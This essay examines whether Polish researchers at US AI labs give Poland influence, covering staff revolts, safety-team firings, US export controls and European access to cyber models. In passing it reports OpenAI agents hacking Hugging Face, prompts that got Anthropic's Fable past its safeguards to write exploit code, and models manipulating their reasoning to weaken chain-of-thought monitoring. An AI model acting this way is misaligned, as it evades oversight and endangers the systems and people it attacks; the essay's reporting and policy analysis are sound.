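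The signatories made up only about 5% of the workforce. Google could easily give up the contract they opposed, which executives told staff was worth $9 million. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. By then it had also become more willing to fire protesters. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it fired more soon afterwards.

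### How OpenAI's staff brought Altman back

The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 was quicker and involved nearly all the staff. The board fired Sam Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. That night the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

Three senior Polish researchers had resigned within hours of Sam Altman's firing, before anyone organised a letter: Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry. This is the episode at OpenAI that looks most like compatriots acting together, and friendship may well explain why they resigned so early. Pachocki and Sidor worked closely on the company's early reasoning models. But Poland had nothing at stake in the dispute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's American president, had resigned before them, and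 nine-tenths of the staff later took the same side.

The staff won partly because investors wanted the same outcome. Many employees also had money to lose, since Altman's dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The revolt also weakened the board, the one body with formal authority to put the company's mission before its profits. Giving staff more power therefore wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

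Altman made Pachocki chief scientist in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, left the company. Pachocki's loyalty may have helped him, though his work on GPT-4 would be enough to explain the promotion.

### Letters about the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, or weapons that select and kill people without human control. By 27 February, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter asking their managers to refuse the same two uses.

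That evening Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the contract respected both limits, but critics doubted that its wording did. A few days later he said OpenAI would add an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for surveillance of Americans, and admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. The signatories can claim some credit for the ban, though many users had also protested by deleting ChatGPT.

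The letter did not stop the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over it. According to Rzeczpospolita, she objected to putting models on secret military networks without proper oversight. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

The ban that OpenAI added protects Americans. A Polish engineer who signed the letter may have helped limit the use of AI in the United States, but did not gain any protection for people in Poland.

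### A petition that the managers signed too

Far more people signed a second statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Employees of competing labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder points out.

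A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 names on the first day: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and the rest from elsewhere. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 two days later. OpenAI had about five times as many signatories as on the February letter.

One reason is surely that the labs' leaders agreed. Fortune (2026) names Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The request also cost the labs nothing at the time, whereas the February letter asked them to turn down a customer. Even so, nearly a quarter of the people on the first day's list withheld their names.

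Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, coined the word "pacing", according to the letter that Korbak and colleagues wrote after their dismissal. Amodei has since used it in the title of an essay, and Pachocki now writes about "future pacing efforts". So an employee without much authority can change how an industry talks about a problem, though Wang lost her job about nine weeks after the petition appeared.

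### Pachocki's September warning

Pachocki published his essay *An Alien Mind* on OpenAI's website on 6 September, three days after the company released its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra. Gizmodo reported that he and Altman had together called in June for an international organisation able to slow the development of the most advanced AI, so he was not defying his employer. Altman also shared the September essay and called it an important post, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polak z OpenAI bije na alarm* (2026).

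Much of the essay concerns OpenAI's practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. Pachocki now says this is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can solve much harder problems than before without writing any reasoning down. He wants commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

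The essay also shows how little freedom competition leaves him. Pachocki writes that greatly speeding up AI research is not necessarily the right choice for researchers as a group. Yet he directs OpenAI's research towards AI that can improve itself, because he thinks the company cannot stay at the frontier otherwise.

OpenAI changed some of its political positions three days later. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced the company's support for four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, cited Pachocki's essay and wrote that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the bills. He attributed the change to the recent jump in what models could do, which had also prompted Pachocki's essay. OpenAI's support also came late, after the legislature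 had passed all four bills and only the governor's decision remained.

### The November proposal

On 22 November Pachocki went further and asked rival labs to agree on common limits. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements, and would stay in place until labs could understand and monitor their models better. Labs would also agree on how to test models and check each other's safety claims.

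Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. A perfect predictor would score 1. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one half scores 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Formally, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct piece. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes as essentially the error that training tries to reduce. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that this logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

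Pachocki thinks perplexity is harder to game than ordinary benchmarks. But a lab can improve a model in other ways after the initial training on text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares downloadable models that have the same perplexity over time. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading labs followed the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

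Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but raised a similar objection, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). He said that perplexity does not track the full range of a model's abilities and that labs could respond to a limit by putting more effort into later training. Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once.

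### What has changed since

The clearest result so far is that OpenAI published its perplexity scores for the first time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the scores give competitors a better idea of where OpenAI stands, and says the decision took some thought. Anthropic then shared information about its own scores. Companies seldom give rivals useful data, and OpenAI probably would not have done so without the support of Pachocki, who runs its research. By the strict definition, he probably influenced a lab, although the change was in what OpenAI publishes, not in how it trains models.

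The larger aim has not been met. Pachocki proposed no figure or date for the first limit. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", but that does not commit the company to stop at any point.

Anthropic went further on its own. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants regulators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Hours after the announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed two safety principles for the whole industry.

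Pachocki probably doesn't deserve all the credit for Anthropic's delay, which came eight days after his proposal. Amodei had already been arguing for slower development, and Pachocki's essay links to one of Amodei's. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause, days before Pachocki and Altman made their own proposal. Pachocki and Amodei were probably responding to the same evidence, and each made it easier for the other to act.

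A voluntary agreement could also expose the labs to lawsuits under competition law. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under American competition law, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that labs would need a waiver from competition law to coordinate their pace, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Even if a chief scientist proposes a limit, only a government can make it clearly lawful for rival labs to agree to it.

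### Whether Pachocki acts as a Pole

The Polish press presents Pachocki's warnings as those of a fellow Pole. Warsaw Business Journal attributed the November proposal to a "Polish scientist at OpenAI", and Rzeczpospolita called him "a Pole from OpenAI" in a September headline.

Pachocki's position and convictions explain his campaign well enough, since people with similar jobs and very different origins also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Kaplan, who holds nearly the same post at Anthropic, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, are American. Zhao, the chief scientist at Meta, took his first degree in Beijing. Poland may have influenced Pachocki through his education, but nothing he has asked for depends on that influence.

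### Zaremba's new job

Wojciech Zaremba is senior because he co-founded OpenAI. In March 2026 he became head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, a role that covers preparing society for dangers such as engineered diseases and unsafe models. The Foundation said that month that it expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

Zaremba can therefore help decide which researchers and projects receive money. This could do a lot for safety outside OpenAI, but running a grant programme does not give him authority over how the company trains or releases a model. The people who have that authority may still listen to him because he is a founder.

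Zaremba's nationality seems to have had little to do with his appointment, since a co-founder of any origin would have been an obvious choice. It could matter more to how he uses the job. A grant to a biosecurity laboratory in Warsaw would benefit Poland, but a foundation with a global purpose should have a better reason for it than where the person in charge was born. If Zaremba knows a good Polish team that an American would have overlooked, that is a better reason, and a country can reasonably hope for this kind of benefit from an emigrant.

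### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Tomek Korbak ranked below Pachocki and Zaremba but worked more directly on the problem. For his doctorate, he studied how to make language models safe. He then worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to keep chains of thought readable. He helped find out why the newest models had become harder to monitor. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI asked to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

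About a month later OpenAI fired Korbak, along with Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation. Korbak says the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he had nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR had been his job.

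His colleague Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni, another colleague, had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he removed confidential details from anything he shared and kept his managers informed. All three deny telling the press about a new technique that reportedly made OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

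Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Korbak thinks the real reason was his months of warnings about monitoring, according to Rzeczpospolita.

OpenAI rejects this. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not said which rules each person broke.

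Without those details, an outsider cannot tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right. The three researchers concede that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while they carried it out, so Korbak could have broken a rule in good faith. A company has good reasons to punish leaks, but it can also enforce vague rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

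Whatever the answer, the consequences for other employees are the same. Korbak and colleagues say that former co-workers are now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Until staff know the rules, cautious employees will tell outside testers less.

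Support from powerful people did not protect Balesni and Korbak. Balesni says he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported it. Korbak agreed with Pachocki that labs must not race to build models nobody can monitor, and the letter Korbak wrote with Balesni quotes Pachocki. Korbak and Pachocki had also contributed to a 2025 paper on the subject, with Korbak as first author. Its roughly 40 authors included Zaremba and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a shared interest in monitoring explains the connection better than a shared country.

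Nationality is also unlikely to explain the dismissal. OpenAI removed three people at once for allegedly breaking the same kind of rule, and Rzeczpospolita identifies only Korbak as Polish. None of the three suggests that OpenAI treated anyone differently because of their nationality.

### Safer AI and gains for Poland

These cases support the claim that staff can change what a lab does, but mostly when they are at the top or in large groups whose demands suit investors or managers. Korbak's work may have made OpenAI's models safer, but a researcher at his level has influence only while his managers trust him. A Polish government planning to place young engineers in labs should expect most of them to stay at or below that level for years.

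Poland's own gains are harder to find. In October 2026 OpenAI both dismissed Korbak, a Polish researcher, and signed its agreement with NASK, so the dismissal evidently did not end Poland's access.

Pachocki's proposed limits could still matter to countries without a leading lab. If the leading labs stopped at an agreed level of ability, a European partnership would have time to catch up to the same limit. If outside auditors had to check that labs kept their promises, state institutes with skilled testers could compete for the work. Poland would benefit only if it had such testers at home, and South Korea or Canada could benefit just as easily, even though OpenAI's chief scientist is Polish.

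## How the United States can shut foreign employees out

In June 2026 the American government barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, including the company's own foreign employees. The ban lasted 18 days and is the best available test of the fourth claim in the case for placement, which is that nobody stops people once they are in the job.

### The June order

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, which anyone could use, has safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. In response to these prompts, Fable identified software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. According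 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The government took the findings more seriously than Anthropic did. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who said the government had tried, without success, to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* confirms that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick said he feared that military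 intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use them, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Public accounts contain little about how foreign staff worked in the meantime, though these employees could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Arel (2026), in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post labelled low-confidence, writes that Anthropic suspended its own access as well as the public's. If so, American employees had no more access than their foreign colleagues. Many employees didn't know why this was happening. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, which retells New York Times reporting, describes managers changing their explanation several times.

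Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, when he sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, a Polish engineer at Anthropic could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

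Under the second letter, access depended on a person's employer. A Pole working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, while a Polish government agency still could not. This is an advantage of working in the United States, but the employee could not have shared that access with the Polish government without breaking the order.

### How showing someone technology becomes an export

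American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If a company in California lets a foreign engineer see controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to that country.

The rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines a person's home country as the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Birthplace and education don't count, so a Warsaw graduate who has since become a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the rule.

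US citizens, including those born abroad, and permanent residents ("green card" holders) are exempt, but people on temporary work visas are not. In June, a false rumour spread online that the order had locked the prominent researcher Andrej Karpathy out of Anthropic's models. He has a green card, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports, so the order did not apply to him.

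Export rules usually distinguish between countries, which helps allies such as Poland. Lutnick's June order instead required a licence for every foreign person, even though it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. The order could also have kept employees at Anthropic's offices in Canada and Britain from using the models, according to New York Times reporting cited in Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026).

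Lutnick may have exceeded his powers. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, partly on these grounds.

Commerce's best argument is probably that a foreign user might extract much of what a model can do through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak. With enough work, an engineer can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but showing someone that version does not count as a deemed export.

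Employees have a weaker defence than customers. Customers see only a model's answers, but some researchers handle its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology. A court could therefore rule that Commerce cannot stop a Polish customer from using Fable but can keep a Polish researcher away from its weights. Policy staff might lose little, but someone who trains models could hardly do the job without them.

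### What Washington can still do

The withdrawal did not give foreign staff a right to stay. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its models, and report malicious activity. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or "should circumstances change". He set no criteria for using this power. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Anthropic would not be guaranteed notice, a hearing or an appeal.

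The June order covered only Anthropic's models, so it did not affect Jakub Pachocki or Wojciech Zaremba at OpenAI. But Commerce can send the same kind of letter to any American company, and it does not publish these letters. It has mostly used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*. The public learned of the June order quickly because hundreds of millions of people had lost a product and Anthropic told them why. A letter about a model still in development, which only employees use, might stay secret.

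This is the shared risk in the earlier calculation, where one event could block all 50 people at once. Spreading Poles across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind protects them from a single company's decision, but not from a decision by the US government. To reduce that risk, some of them would have to work for European institutions or governments.

### Visas, clearances and foreign-agent law

Many foreign researchers need a visa to work for an American lab. For several common types, including the H-1B for skilled workers, the employer must state on the application whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with the worker. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment to many new H-1B applications, initially for a year. A lab can afford this for a senior researcher more easily than a small safety organisation can for a new graduate.

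Speaking up is also riskier for employees on visas. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. Tomek Korbak's former colleagues at OpenAI have said they have been afraid to speak since his dismissal, and those who need the company's sponsorship to stay in the United States have more reason to be afraid.

A green card removes most of these difficulties, but not the need for a security clearance. The US government normally gives clearances only to citizens. A Polish citizen with a green card could help train a model for OpenAI and then be unable to see how the military uses it on a classified network. This seriously limits someone who joined the lab to influence military uses of AI.

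Confidentiality applies to all lab employees, including Americans. A lab can dismiss or sue an employee who reveals its secrets, and stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 15 years. If export controls cover the information, sharing it with an official in Warsaw may also be an illegal export.

Two more laws concern people who act for foreign governments. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 can require people to register with the Justice Department if they try to influence American policy or public opinion at a foreign government's request. Section 951 of the federal criminal code covers more kinds of conduct, but the foreign government must have closer control over the person. Anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction without first notifying the attorney general can face up to ten years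 in prison under that section.

Ordinary work at a lab breaks neither law. A Polish researcher who decides on her own to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition to the US government, is expressing an opinion. If a minister in Warsaw had asked her to sign and to recruit colleagues, she might have to register. Prosecution would be unlikely, since the Justice Department said in 2025 that it would bring criminal charges under these laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. But her employer could still decide that she was a security risk.

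### Why calling employees a national lever could backfire

A Polish minister might please voters by announcing that Polish researchers at OpenAI give the country leverage over the company, but the researchers would then have to explain to OpenAI's security staff a relationship with the Polish government that might not exist.

Nobody has shown that a European researcher has lost a job or access to a project because their country boasted of having its own people inside a lab. The danger is an inference from how American officials have treated other people. The Carnegie Endowment found that prosecutors brought weak cases against Chinese researchers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Washington worried about the links to China of one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a telecommunications company in South Korea, a US ally. If links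 to a third country can cause trouble for a company from an allied country, an ally's open claim to have its own people inside a lab could plausibly cause trouble for those people.

The lab's standing in Washington also matters. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, though not over who worked there, and Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled the company out. Such a dispute can affect foreign employees who have done nothing to attract attention.

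How a programme describes itself therefore affects the people it helps. AI Safety Poland can offer career advice without asking anyone to serve Poland, and its recruits can truthfully say that they were not asked to. If a ministry paid for the same advice and expected reports in return, the recruits would be in a much worse position.

Polish employees are safest from being shut out if they become American citizens, but someone who has settled permanently in San Francisco may have less reason to keep in touch with officials in Warsaw.

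### Why the order may not be repeated

The order did not last long, partly because it hurt Americans. Anthropic lost sales of its best products just after filing to go public, and American companies lost tools they had begun to use. More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Labs also need their foreign staff. Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that applying the same restrictions to every lab might make it illegal to develop leading models, because so many foreigners work on them. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the foreign share of Anthropic's staff. Arel had seen estimates from 30% to 70%, a range so wide that people were evidently guessing. Even 30% would be hard to replace quickly. Lutnick seems to have accepted this, or at least seen little danger in those employees,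 since his exemption of 26 June let them back four days before he lifted the restrictions on the public version.

These are good reasons to doubt that Washington will soon expel every foreigner from American AI, but they apply less to a narrower order. In June, Anton Leicht, quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, wrote that the administration had chosen the most ill-conceived form of access restriction possible, and that its legal flaws and domestic costs would probably defeat it. An order covering only the weights of one unreleased model could avoid both problems, because customers would notice nothing and the legal basis would be stronger. It would also be easier to comply with, since any employer can find out which of its staff need a visa, while Anthropic could not check the nationality of millions of users in an evening.

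Labs would resist losing their best people, so a narrow order would probably have exceptions. Pachocki would be a strong candidate for an exception if he needed one, but a recent graduate whom a placement programme had just helped into a junior job would not.

Allied governments could also ask for exemptions for their citizens. They could cite a precedent from 2024, when Commerce removed many export licence requirements for Australia and Britain as part of their defence pact with the United States. But Poland might not get the same treatment. In January 2025 the Biden administration named 18 allies whose companies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, under a rule that the Trump administration later abandoned. Poland was not among them, although Pachocki was already OpenAI's chief scientist and Zaremba was one of its founders.

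No ally visibly won the exemption in June either. Anthropic's managers negotiated with the Commerce Department, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) names co-founder Tom Brown as the person who met Lutnick. The foreign employees regained access because of their employer, whichever country they came from.

Another ban might even help Europe by sending home researchers it could not otherwise afford to recruit. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany responded to the order by calling for more AI capacity of their own. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain. Researchers shut out of a lab in San Francisco would be useful to such a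 project if it had enough chips for them by the time they arrived.

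## Whether labs favour the countries their researchers come from

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI and NASK, the Polish state institute that runs the cyber response team CERT Polska, announced an agreement on AI safety research. OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders are Polish, and its regional head of policy, Tom Duff Gordon, mentioned the company's Polish scientists when welcoming the deal. If labs favour the countries their researchers come from, Poland's dealings with OpenAI are the most likely place to see it.

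### What OpenAI and NASK agreed

OpenAI calls the document an agreement "to explore collaboration" on AI safety, security and technical research. NASK's AI Safety Research Center, which serves as Poland's state AI institute, is responsible for NASK's share of the work. NASK created the center from its AI division in December 2024. Stanciuc reports that the two organisations plan to evaluate advanced systems, look for weaknesses in them and improve their safeguards.

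EconoTimes' *Poland's NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no budget, schedule, first projects or evaluation methods, and does not name any model for NASK to test. The signed document may be more specific, but under the published terms OpenAI could meet its obligations by holding a few meetings.

OpenAI also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to its staff. It wants countries to test models and report incidents in compatible ways, so that one government can use another's findings, and it presented the NASK agreement as part of that effort. An undated OpenAI document on its programme for foreign governments lists "a broad international coalition to promote U.S.-built democratic AI" among its guiding principles, so the company would be glad to include Poland whoever OpenAI's chief scientist was.

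The favouritism explanation still has some support. When South Korea signed a similar agreement in June, VOI listed only the United States, Britain and Japan as earlier signatories, so Poland was among the first EU members to get one. OpenAI had other possible partners in the EU, since France had launched an evaluation institute in early 2025 and Germany has one too. Because the agreement requires so little of OpenAI, a recommendation from a respected colleague could have been enough to secure it.

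### What CERT Polska did with OpenAI's models

Poland's earlier gain from OpenAI was more concrete. On 2 July, NASK announced that CERT Polska had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for finding and repairing security flaws. Duff Gordon also commented on this announcement, but gave a different reason for working with Poland. In a statement quoted by the Polish technology site CentrumXP, he praised the Polish partners' technical knowledge and experience of countering cyberattacks, and did not mention the Poles at OpenAI.

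Either compliment may be mere courtesy, but the July one at least fits what CERT Polska did next. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes how the team found six flaws in the software of a widely used make of router. Two of them together let an attacker take full control of a router without a password if its remote login service was open to the internet. Attackers had been doing this since at least 2 September. The manufacturer issued fixes and, for the first time, sent an alert to the phones of customers who had its app.

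Before the models did this, the Polish researchers built an isolated laboratory of routers, wrote rules for safe testing and chose which parts of the software to examine. An AI agent then set up machines, compared versions of the software and wrote scripts to check suspected flaws. One especially effective method was to model each communication protocol as a series of stages, then have the agent try skipping, repeating or reordering the stages. People confirmed every finding on a real system. CERT Polska says that the models greatly sped up the analysis, but that preparing the laboratory and verifying the results took the most labour.

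A government without such a team would have got much less out of the same access. The dates also suggest another explanation for the October agreement. OpenAI gave the team a model in July, the team produced a result worth advertising in September, and OpenAI signed a wider agreement with the team's parent institute the following month. The company's announcement cited the router work.

### OpenAI was offering access to most of Europe

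NASK said Poland was the third country in Europe to receive GPT-5.5-Cyber, but this is weak evidence of special treatment because other countries were close behind. OpenAI began a limited preview of the model on 7 May and released the full version on 22 June. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), by 8 July the company had set up cyber partnerships with eight countries, four of them in the EU, and with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, all in the previous month. Poland's head start over the slowest of these partners was therefore a few weeks at most, and may have been only a few days.

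OpenAI had also been seeking partners. In May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to OpenAI's new cyber model, and said the company had begun contacting member states. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, attributes this partly to competition. Anthropic was refusing European requests for its own cyber model, Claude Mythos, and OpenAI saw a chance to present itself as the more helpful supplier.

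So Poland may just have been quick to accept an offer that OpenAI was making to much of Europe. Polish researchers might have helped speed this up, but their influence isn't needed to explain why OpenAI approached Warsaw.

### Who got to test Mythos, and when

Anthropic was much more selective. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and gave it to 12 large American companies and about 40 other organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it and published its results within a week.

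The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

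A month later the institute had a newer version to test, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

EU members had nothing comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* recounts that Politico contacted eight national cyber agencies in April, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency a useful understanding of how the model worked but no chance to test it. In early May the director of the EU's AI Office told the European Parliament that her discussions with Anthropic had not led to access either. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the risks with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice.

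The Commission's spokesman responded by warning that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the British results appeared, and the Commission confirmed this on the 10th. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA still had no access to it.

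The American export order accounts for 18 days of the delay in June, but ENISA waited another ten weeks for access after Washington lifted it. The Commission's new powers may have helped, since access came less than six weeks after they took effect. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had promised access two months before it faced any penalty for refusing.

ENISA had a very different experience with OpenAI. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that by 10 September the agency also had GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had launched a month earlier, and GPT-6 Astra, which was a week old. The agency and the European market were the same in both cases, so much of what a government gets evidently depends on how each lab chooses to distribute its models.

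### Why Britain's institute got in

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington that the institute had done well because of early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. CEPA's writer holds a Google fellowship, which may have influenced the article's favourable view of a body that has no power over Google, but the institute's resources support Bradley's explanation.

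The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, also advises the prime minister. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute has been measuring what AI can do in cyberattacks since 2023, so it already had the tests when Anthropic needed an outside opinion on Mythos.

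The EU's AI Office employs a similar number of people, a little over 125, but they must also administer a large law. The Decoder adds that the Office has lost good candidates because of rigid pay scales and months of internal procedure, while the British institute can pay above normal civil service rates. Poland is further behind. In August, NASK (2026) announced that one of its researchers had won a grant of about 1.2 million złoty for a project on testing the safety of AI models. The British institute spends that much in under two days, although the grant is for one project and is not the centre's whole budget.

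Google DeepMind's headquarters in London also helped. Because of it, many people who understood advanced models already lived in the city, and the institute hired some of them. CEPA says these hires helped the institute win the companies' trust. DeepMind itself could hardly have persuaded Anthropic, a competitor, to share an unreleased model.

Britain therefore benefited from people who left the labs to work for the government. This is close to the reverse of talent placement, although the two could be stages in one career. A Polish engineer who spent five years at OpenAI and then joined NASK would follow much the same path as Leung. Such a person's nationality does not matter much, provided the government can clear them for secret work.

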